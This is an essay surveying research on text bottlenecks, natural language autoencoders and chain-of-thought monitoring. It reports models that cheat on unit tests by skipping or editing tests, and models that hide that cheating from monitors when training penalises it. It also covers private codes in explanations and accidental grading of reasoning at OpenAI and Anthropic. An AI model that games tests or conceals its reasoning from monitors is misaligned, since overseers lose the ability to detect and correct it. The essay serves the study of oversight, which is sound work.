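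The concept loss largely prevents a concept bottleneck from simply swapping concepts, but the risk returns when designers omit the concept labels to save money. The risk grows if the network must also learn the rules, because a wrong rule can then compensate for wrong concepts. The review calls these combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and reports that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Even a network with correct concepts may have learned the wrong rule.

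### Modules without assigned jobs

Designers could instead leave the modules unnamed and hope that training divides the work sensibly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on artificial tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest tasks, each rule was a different weighted sum of two numbers, and the input stated which rule applied. The network had as many modules as there were rules, and its output was a weighted mixture of theirs:

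output = p₁ × (output of module 1) + p₂ × (output of module 2) + …

The network learned the weights p along with everything else. In the ideal outcome, each rule would have one module to itself.

Across about 20,000 trained models, the modules rarely handled one rule each. Some went almost unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Letting the weights depend only on the rule number helped slightly.

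Networks in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks could have represented the same solution, and they had unlimited training examples. With the swapped digits, the right and wrong solutions had the same loss, but here the right division of labour would generally have reduced the loss, and training still didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each model, so more careful training might do better. They suggest adding a loss term that spreads the work evenly across modules.

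Modules can share work evenly without specialising, because modules chosen at random are all used equally often. One of the paper's main measures of specialisation accepts any one-to-one match between modules and rules, so people would still have to find out which module does what.

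## Natural language autoencoders: a text bottleneck trained end to end

Training can make a module stop doing the job it is named for. It can similarly make words lose their ordinary meanings when one network writes text, another reads it, and both train for a shared result. Researchers saw words change meaning this way in small dialogue systems years before the AI company Anthropic built a text bottleneck to explain the inner workings of its language models.

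### Language drift

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then negotiated with each other and were rewarded for the value of the items they won. When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one agent and gave the other one update on human dialogues after every four reward-based updates. The learning agent then scored 7.1 points out of 10 against its frozen partner, up from 5.4. Against people it scored 4.3, down from 4.7, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

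Researchers call this divergence language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela measured it in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) using two translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. Both started out competent. The first then earned reward when its English helped the second produce the right German, while the second learned to translate whatever the first wrote. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

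| Training | English in the middle | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with reward for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Letting the English drift improved the German by only about two points over leaving the first translator unchanged. Both constraints improved the German further, so training had settled on a poor code in the garbled English, and keeping the search close to real English led to a better one.

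A reward for fluency alone does not require a message's ordinary English meaning to match what the speaker wants to convey. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker who wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and says that democracy is a political system. The sentence is perfect English, and a partner who has learned the convention will understand it. The picture reward is meant to prevent this by checking the English against a photograph of the scene.

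Other remedies limit what training can change. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) study a game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener must pick it out. Their method freezes a captioning model and trains only a second component, which chooses among 20 captions that the model proposes. The captions stay as fluent as the frozen model can make them, but the choice among 20 can still carry up to 4.3 bits of information that no caption states. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead train a copy of the agent on the task, train the original to imitate the copy's messages, and repeat the process. This reduced drift in a toy game and in translation.

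Drift has since become a concern for language models that reason in writing. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define it as the average KL divergence between human language and what the model writes, including its final answer. They prove that training only on reward for correct answers puts no upper limit on drift, while training to imitate a fixed set of examples does. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward. This second result is weaker than it sounds because the measure includes the answer. A model that reasoned in plain English would still count as drifting without limit as it became more certain of right answers than people are. The translators are a practical example of how a constraint on language can improve the result.

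### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes an autoencoder with text in the middle. Its input is an activation, here the whole vector a language model holds for one token at one layer. A verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs about the vector, and a reconstructor estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone.

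Both are modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the vector in the place where it would normally receive a word, along with an instruction to describe it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the vector came from. Training lowers the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the text that the verbaliser wrote about it, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from that text. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

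FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation, so a system that always returned h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance between activations and h̄ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but no gradient passes through sampled words, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces those that led to smaller reconstruction errors. As with text highlights, a chance habit of wording could grow into a private code, because the reconstructor trains on the verbaliser's latest texts at every step.

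The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Two other parts of the procedure keep it in English. The first is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and writes what a model "must be thinking about" where each one stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Together they reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training begins.

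The second is a KL penalty, which measures drift from the verbaliser's word probabilities just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). It limits how far the writing can change, whatever the purpose of the change. It can penalise a true new statement as much as a coded one, and may not penalise a false statement in the style of the summaries at all.

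### Signs of hidden encoding

The system has the same basic design as the image translators that hid photographs in street maps. Text can hide less information than an image, but if each token in a 500-token explanation concealed one bit, the explanation would conceal 500 bits, which is more than enough for a fact such as whether the model suspects it is being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encoding by rewriting the explanations and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If the reconstructor relied on exact wording or layout, a rewrite that kept the meaning should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating the text into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and these drops did not grow during training.

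Two other rewrites hurt reconstruction much more, and that gap may have grown late in training. One compressed the text into two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims, among other changes. The researchers don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That explanation is fair for the summary but less convincing for the coherence rewrite, since two contradictory claims can't both be true and a person would learn little from the pair. If the reconstructor used them anyway, it was getting something from them beyond their plain meaning.

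The clearest warning came from early runs without the warm start, in some of which the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The verbaliser in these runs had never received an activation in place of a word and tended to write nonsense from the beginning, so they are better evidence that the reward can rise without readable English than that optimising it destroys good English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the system would probably hide information with enough optimisation, but they have not seen this in their warm-started runs.

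Other measures were less reassuring than the paraphrase test. Writing quality fell steadily during training, perhaps partly because of a logarithm applied to the reward; informal runs without it produced noticeably better writing at the same FVE. The verbaliser's text also contained many false claims about the passage, at a rate that stayed roughly flat. For example, it might name a particular Korean chronicle when the passage discussed Korean historical records without mentioning that chronicle. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims to believe.

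There is also good evidence that much of the text means roughly what it appears to mean. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation indicated that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This effect would not be expected if the reconstructor used "rabbit" as an arbitrary code word.

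The explanations also help a reader that never trained with the verbaliser. In one test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An outside auditor can't use a private code, so this gain must have come from the readable content. Anthropic still advises people to read the explanations for their themes and not to trust single claims.

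### Starting from false statements

Because the autoencoder depends so heavily on the warm start, the content of the summaries matters. Independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, using Anthropic's released code and changing only the summaries.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add it every time, but reward-based training removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The researchers attribute this to the verbaliser's 150-token limit, since a sentence that never changes uses up tokens without giving the reconstructor any information. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries through metaphors. These disappeared slightly more slowly, with 9% of explanations mentioning Carthage after 100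 steps and 0.6% after 200.

For the harder test, Claude had to work out what mattered in each passage and write a false summary that was still related to it. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Another Claude model later judged the verbalisers' claims about 1,000 new passages. A claim counted as "plausible" if it was true of the passage, whether or not it described anything in the model's processing.

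| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbaliser that started from false summaries nearly caught up with the control on reconstruction, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The control's text became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. Over this stretch of training, its FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 while its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds.

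The researchers offer two explanations. One is that reconstruction depends almost entirely on a few true details, and the false claims mostly contribute little. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more to reconstruction than the others. A verbaliser trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

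The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If passages about crafts tend to produce false claims about Portugal, then a mention of Portugal indicates that the passage is about crafts. That would be hidden encoding, since the text would convey something other than what it states.

The last-paragraph result favours the first explanation. But the Carthage experiments make it hard to believe that the false claims do nothing, because training quickly removed words that carried no information, yet kept the false claims or replaced them with other false ones. Both explanations may be partly right. Changing the false claims at random and measuring the loss in FVE would help distinguish the two explanations.

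The test covered one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 training documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate: 64% of its claims about themes were judged plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version. Larger models may therefore write more accurate explanations, but it isn't possible to tell which ones do from their FVE.

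Šekrst and Geld give a general reason for this. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but a text can do that without describing the activation correctly. A nickname, for example, can identify one person in a room and still describe them poorly.

### What a paraphrase test can rule out

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the claims, so if reconstruction survives paraphrasing, most of what the reconstructor uses can't be in punctuation, layout or the choice between synonyms. The evidence on this narrow point is fairly strong, because two other researchers reached similar results on released Qwen verbalisers. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, scored reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and measured how much of the score each change preserved.

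| Change to the explanation | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.89 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.83 |
| Function words such as "the" hidden | 0.85 |
| Words shuffled | 0.37 |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 |

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) expected to find a private code but did not. When an outside model reworded an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for an unrelated conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way, but this is weak evidence of a code because word order also carries ordinary meaning. About 5% of the rewordings seriously damaged the reconstruction, and reading them did not reveal which ones. The outside model was also closely related to the verbaliser, so the two could share writing patterns that a less similar model would have changed.

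The test can't detect a code made of claims, because paraphrasing a false statement preserves the false claim. Dingeto found such codes in a setting where he knew every fact. He trained small networks on stories built from a template, then trained a verbaliser and reconstructor on the networks' activations. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser placed her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another false word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was using both. In another set of stories, the verbaliser used a detail that the story had not yet reached to carry the code, so the activation could not have contained that detail.

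Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard runs. To show that they were specific to the original verbaliser and reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's texts. The share of claims in the coded positions that affected the result was 53% to 89% with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the new one. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. Rewording "at the market" as "in the marketplace" or translating the text into French would probably have left the code intact.

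The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the underlying network to keep the chosen facts easy to read from its activations. This raised the network's loss by only 0.001 nats. On a small pretrained language model, the same approach raised the share of true words from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction still depended on some false wording. The approach helps only with facts designers choose in advance, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps if later training drops the requirement.

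A verbaliser can also pass a paraphrase test without being truthful. Denamganaï compared explanations with copies in which one claim had been changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor scored the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of chance. The false copies increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Changing the wording therefore affected reconstruction more than changing a fact. The 60.2% may underestimate how well the reconstructor detects false claims, because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims.

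Finally, hidden information can be important even if removing it lowers FVE only slightly. FVE averages over everything in the activation, including grammar, topic and the last word. A single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model represents its input as a likely test, might account for less than 1% of the variance. If paraphrasing destroyed a code that carried only that fact, FVE could fall from just 0.70 to 0.69.

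## Chains of thought when training grades the reasoning

A natural language autoencoder describes a computation that another model has already carried out. A reasoning model instead writes a chain of thought, which is text for its own use, before it answers or acts. People, or a second language model acting as a monitor, can read this text to find out what the reasoning model is about to do. How much they learn depends partly on what training rewards.

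### Rewarding results

Reasoning models learn largely by trial and error. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each success beats the average by 0.75 and each failure falls short by 0.25. Training then moves the weights in this direction:

sum over attempts of (reward − average reward) × (gradient of the log-probability of the whole attempt)

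Under outcome reward, a form of task pressure, nothing grades the chain of thought. Training still reinforces it when an attempt succeeds, because the attempt includes the reasoning as well as the code. If the model writes that it will skip the tests, skips them and gets the reward, both the plan and the act become more likely.

For long calculations, the chain of thought works much like a bottleneck. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. To continue the calculation, it has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer as text.

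But the answer can depend on more than the written reasoning. The model can still read the original question when it answers, as if the part of the bird network that reads the scores also received the photograph. Attention also carries internal vectors from earlier tokens to later ones, and these can hold information that the words don't show. Anything the model can work out within its layers can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

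*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) argues that a monitor can work without a strict bottleneck. If a model decides on an action internally and then describes it accurately, the description predicts the action without having caused it. The paper therefore focuses mainly on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a behaviour such as cheating from what it can observe.

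### Catching a model that cheats on tests

Baker and colleagues first monitored a frontier model, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, during training. The model had to add features to existing software until it passed a set of unit tests, which are short programs that each check whether one piece of code works. It discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards.

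The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model with a simple instruction to look for cheating. One version received only the model's actions and final output, while another also received its chain of thought. The table also includes a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, which received all three.

| Monitor | Early exits caught (%) | Skipped tests caught (%) | Both tricks caught (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
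| GPT-4o, without the chain of thought | 40 | 80 | 60 | 81 |
| GPT-4o, with it | 93 | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with it | 17 | 6 | 12 | 83 |

Precision here is the share of flagged attempts that used one of the two tricks. It understates how often the monitors were right, because they also flagged other kinds of cheating. In one case, the model found a compiled copy of the reference solution, left in the task by mistake, and copied the code from it.

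The reasoning was often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack". This is good evidence that a chain of thought can stay informative when training rewards only outcomes. However, the detection rates cover only two known tricks, and nobody can calculate a rate for undiscovered cheating. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so its low scores may reflect trouble with long instructions more than trouble recognising cheats.

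### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

If a monitor can recognise plans to cheat, designers may be tempted to penalise those plans during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on the same kind of task. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the model's edits to the tests. The monitor, again GPT-4o, received only the chain of thought.

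When training rewarded only outcomes, the model learned to cheat more and more, and its chain of thought openly described the cheating. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case.

In a second run, an attempt earned the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. Early on, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than before. Later it started cheating at a substantial rate, though less than the model trained without the monitor, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one published example, the model discusses possible causes of a bug in its chain of thought, then replaces the check in a test with a line that does nothing.

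In item 27, Yudkowsky had predicted this mixture of better behaviour and behaviour that is harder to detect. The result also counts against the reply, reported by Nanda, that penalising clumsy deceivers would steer training away from skilled ones. The monitor penalised clumsy cheating, but training still produced cheating that it missed.

The researchers compared this with using the monitor only as a filter, with no effect on the weights. The model made up to 32 attempts, stopping when the monitor accepted one. From about a quarter of the way through training, cheating increased among the accepted solutions of the model trained against the monitor, but it stayed low among those of the filtered model. By midway through training, the filtered model often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything acceptable, which is inconvenient but lets the designers see that something is wrong.

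A monitor can put some pressure on the chain of thought even when its output is not part of the reward. OpenAI's staff fixed the weaknesses in training tasks that they found through the monitor, so cheating that the monitor missed could still earn reward. Baker and colleagues had no evidence that this had affected the reasoning, but they thought it could.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers against applying strong optimization pressure to chains of thought. If users need a presentable version, a separate model can write a summary.

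### How far the result reaches

The experiment made cheating easy to hide, because the monitor did not see the model's actions and editing a test takes little planning. A monitor that also saw the actions might have noticed the edited test. The model had learned to bypass its written reasoning, and nothing suggests that the innocent-looking words encoded its decision to cheat.

A model that could do difficult reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else would be a greater threat to monitors than one that could only hide a message. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn such reasoning much less readily than they learn to hide messages, though it is possible.

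However, hiding can spread to tasks that were not in training. Later experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and four sets of multiple-choice questions that leaked information such as a grader's incorrect scores. Training rewarded the models for using the leaks, which their instructions said to ignore, and penalised any reasoning that revealed this use. After training on three sets, the models also exploited the leaks in the fourth, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened on medical questions where agreeing with a user's false belief could cause harm. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, and none of these tasks required reasoning to cheat, so the results don't establish how often hiding would spread in commercial training.

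### Grading only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) gives two reasons why leaving the reasoning ungraded may not solve the problem. The first is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training a model to make its outputs look safe may also make its reasoning look safe.

The other reason follows from the formula for outcome reward. Suppose a model's final answer is more likely to mention cheating when its reasoning discusses it openly. A monitor that reads only the answer penalises attempts whose answers mention cheating, and the penalty makes every part of those attempts less likely, including the honest reasoning. Attempts whose reasoning never mentions cheating are penalised less often, so training reinforces them.

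Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. Designers can use separate models to write the reasoning and the output, or apply the output penalty only to the words of the output. The Qwen experiments support the concern. In some runs, the model's reasoning became less open even when the penalty applied only to a summary it wrote afterward. This happened on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

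In both cases, a monitor still graded something. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models without a monitor, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. They trained three open models with about 20 to 120 billion weights on three tasks, and ran each combination three times. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

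The last column below gives a monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the monitor flags behaviour caused by the faulty reward and does not flag other attempts. Each range covers the three models.

| What the instructions asked for | What the reward favoured | Attempts that broke the instructions (%) | Monitorability |
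|---|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100 | 0.08–0.31 |
| Fair scores for two equally popular answers | A higher score for Google's Gemini model | 93–100 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests but not all | 59–67 | 0.00–0.27 |

On average, models broke the instructions in 5% of attempts with correct rewards and 87% with faulty ones. The monitor flagged 18% of the violations that occurred with faulty rewards. The models usually still discussed the instructions in their chains of thought but did not follow them in their outputs. On the word-limit task, for example, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times that many words.

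Baker's model had been almost entirely open under outcome reward alone. These models were less open, most likely because their misbehaviour needed no planning. Baker's model had to work out how to defeat the tests in a particular piece of software, whereas writing too much or favouring one company's answers can become a habit. Baker and colleagues had also noticed that monitors were worse at catching simple tricks that exploit superficial patterns in a grader.

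Yan and Hewitt's monitor received the instructions and the reasoning but not the output, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a full monitoring system would perform. With access to the output, a program that counted words would have caught every long answer. The coding results also varied greatly between runs, and one model's average score of 0.27 had a standard deviation of 0.27.

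### A penalty for departing from the original model

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a KL penalty, like the one that helped keep the autoencoder's text in readable English. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that the penalty can also make readable reasoning less informative.

Researchers trained open models on programming problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time. The instructions described three weaknesses in the tests and asked the models not to exploit them, but the reward depended on passing the tests. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses. Their reasoning described the cheating in a run without a KL penalty, but often did not match what the model did in a run with one.

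To check whether this was chance, the researchers repeated the comparison on Olmo-3-32b with three random starting points. The KL penalty made the reasoning less faithful each time. On Qwen-2.5-32b, much of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly all of it was unfaithful with the penalty. Another language model judged whether the reasoning matched the behaviour, so these results depend on that model's accuracy.

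A simple version of the training objective shows how this can happen:

objective = reward − β × (sum over tokens of log(probability now / original probability))

The researchers set β to 0.02 and gave a reward of 4 for a successful cheat. Suppose the model writes a 20-token remark about a weakness in the tests, and each token is now ten times as likely as it was in the original model. The log ratios sum to 20 × ln 10, or about 46, so the penalty for the remark is 0.02 × 46, or 0.92. If the remark is necessary for finding the cheat, the reward of 4 outweighs this penalty. But if the model can cheat just as well without the remark, leaving it out avoids the penalty and keeps the full reward.

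The actual penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss. Applying it to the code but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Adding a penalty of 0.5 for unfaithfulness, compared with the reward of 4, made the reasoning match the behaviour.

As a side effect, the models whose reasoning described their cheating behaved worse on other tests of misalignment than those whose reasoning hid it. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. If so, designers might sometimes have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that picks up less bad behaviour from cheating.

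These were preliminary experiments with three fixed weaknesses, and the researchers don't know which companies use such a penalty. Even so, a developer could truthfully report that no grader ever received the reasoning even if its training had put pressure on that reasoning, so the researchers want companies to disclose such implicit rewards too.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

Developers who want to keep reasoning out of the reward can still include it by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had received chains of thought during some of the training behind GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models. It found the problem after it built a system to detect such errors and ran it on past training.

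For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, although it still expects a loss under enough pressure. Its case rested on three kinds of evidence:

- Giving graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave.
- The monitorability score stayed about the same over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
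- In separate experiments, deliberate grading of the reasoning did not change the properties that the researchers measured. All but one of these experiments affected more attempts than the error had in any released model.

OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's published assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its author estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

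The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review mistakenly gives 150 in a million.) The average effect on the grader would be too small to notice, and the monitorability score might not change, but the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal.

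Whether 15 attempts in a million is enough depends on the total number of attempts, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer suspects that at this scale of training, even a tiny fraction could be larger than most published experiments on the subject. He considers it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error taught the models to leave out signs of misaligned goals. Even then, he expects a monitor would catch most harmful actions, because the model would probably continue to reason openly about how to carry them out. However, developers would lose an early warning that the model had bad goals.

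The reviewer also notes that OpenAI's case depends heavily on trust, and would not be convincing at all if readers assumed that the company had reported only favourable evidence.

### Repeated errors at Anthropic

A larger share of training was affected at Anthropic, which reported in April 2026 that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only office work, tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

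Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes earlier incidents of this kind. Training had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought. A separate error then affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

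Redwood argues that the 8% error should have been easy to find. Someone who read the exact input to the reward code for 100 random episodes would have had a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one affected episode. For the smaller error, the chance would have been at most about 1%. Developers could catch more cases automatically by changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes, a simple form of ablation. Redwood estimates that a reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

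According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that at least 2.7% of episodes were still exposed for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. New controls are meant to reduce that share to less than 0.1%.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the earlier error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. To test for hidden encoding, Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not drop, so the model was probably not relying on a code in the exact wording. As with the autoencoders, this test can't show whether the text left something out.

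Anthropic accepts that a model may omit important information from its reasoning text, and that reading the text does not reliably show whether the model is attempting something harmful. But if a topic is missing from the text, Anthropic expects that the model has not reasoned about it in many successive steps, because any reasoning the model doesn't write out would have to fit within its layers.

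Redwood praised OpenAI in a post for apparently not grading its models' reasoning during training. Weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded it by accident. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its reasoning was graded.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, believes that Claude models express less of their reasoning in text than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that training is largely responsible but that the accidents are not the main cause. Claude models don't separate reasoning sharply from output and sometimes reason in the output itself, so pressure on the output probably affects both, much as Drori and colleagues described. The examples used to start the training may also have shown models acting on considerations that did not appear in their reasoning. He thinks this kind of pressure mostly changes how readily a model writes down reasoning it could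 do without text, and does less to improve its ability to reason without text.

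## Chains of thought when the model needs the text less

Training can change how readily a model writes down its reasoning, but a model can't leave out text it needs to reach an answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the tendency to write reasoning down "propensity" and the need to do so "necessity". They think monitoring can rely more on necessity, because a model that has learned to avoid detection might stop writing down reasoning when it doesn't need to.

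### Text as working memory

Their argument builds on the fact that a transformer must write down intermediate results to get past its fixed number of layers. Attention can't get round this limit, because it lets a layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. For a model with L layers, this gives:

longest chain of dependent steps ≈ L × (tokens written + 1)

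If each layer does one step, a 100-layer model must write at least nine tokens to finish a 1,000-step calculation. It will usually need many more, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The need to write follows from the architecture, but readability has a less secure basis, the ordinary use of language that a model learns in pretraining by predicting mostly human-written text.

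They also admit that even on a hard task, the text might show only harmless reasoning if the incriminating part is short enough to stay inside the network. They think the most serious harms are likely, but not certain, to require long reasoning.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" lists four developments that could make chains of thought less informative. Three would change what the text says. Much more reinforcement learning on results would make the language drift, grading the reasoning would shape it directly, and grading final answers would shape it indirectly. The fourth, new architectures that let models reason at length in internal vectors, could remove the need to write the text.

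### More computation for each written word

Suppose one model solves a problem in 5,000 written tokens and another solves it in 50. A reward for correct answers is the same for both. If the second model does the missing steps within its layers, those steps bypass the text. This requires neither a penalty on the text nor a code hidden in its wording. A monitor could then learn much less from the text, even if every remaining sentence were accurate.

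Pretraining directly rewards the ability to compute answers without writing out the steps. A web page might state that 37 × 24 = 888 without showing any working. A model that computes 888 within its layers predicts that page better than a model that has to guess, so gradient descent favours doing arithmetic internally long before anyone asks the model to reason in text.

Designers can also increase the computation behind each token. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a technique called recurrent depth, or looping, which passes information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model uses some of its layers two or more times before it writes a token. A model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while using less memory. In the formula above, looping through every layer twice doubles L and roughly halves the number of tokens needed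 for a given chain of steps.

In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in GPT-6 Astra, then its new flagship model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, addressed how much difference it makes, writing that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who worked there at the time, said the company believed the cause was a jump in intelligence, not architectural changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

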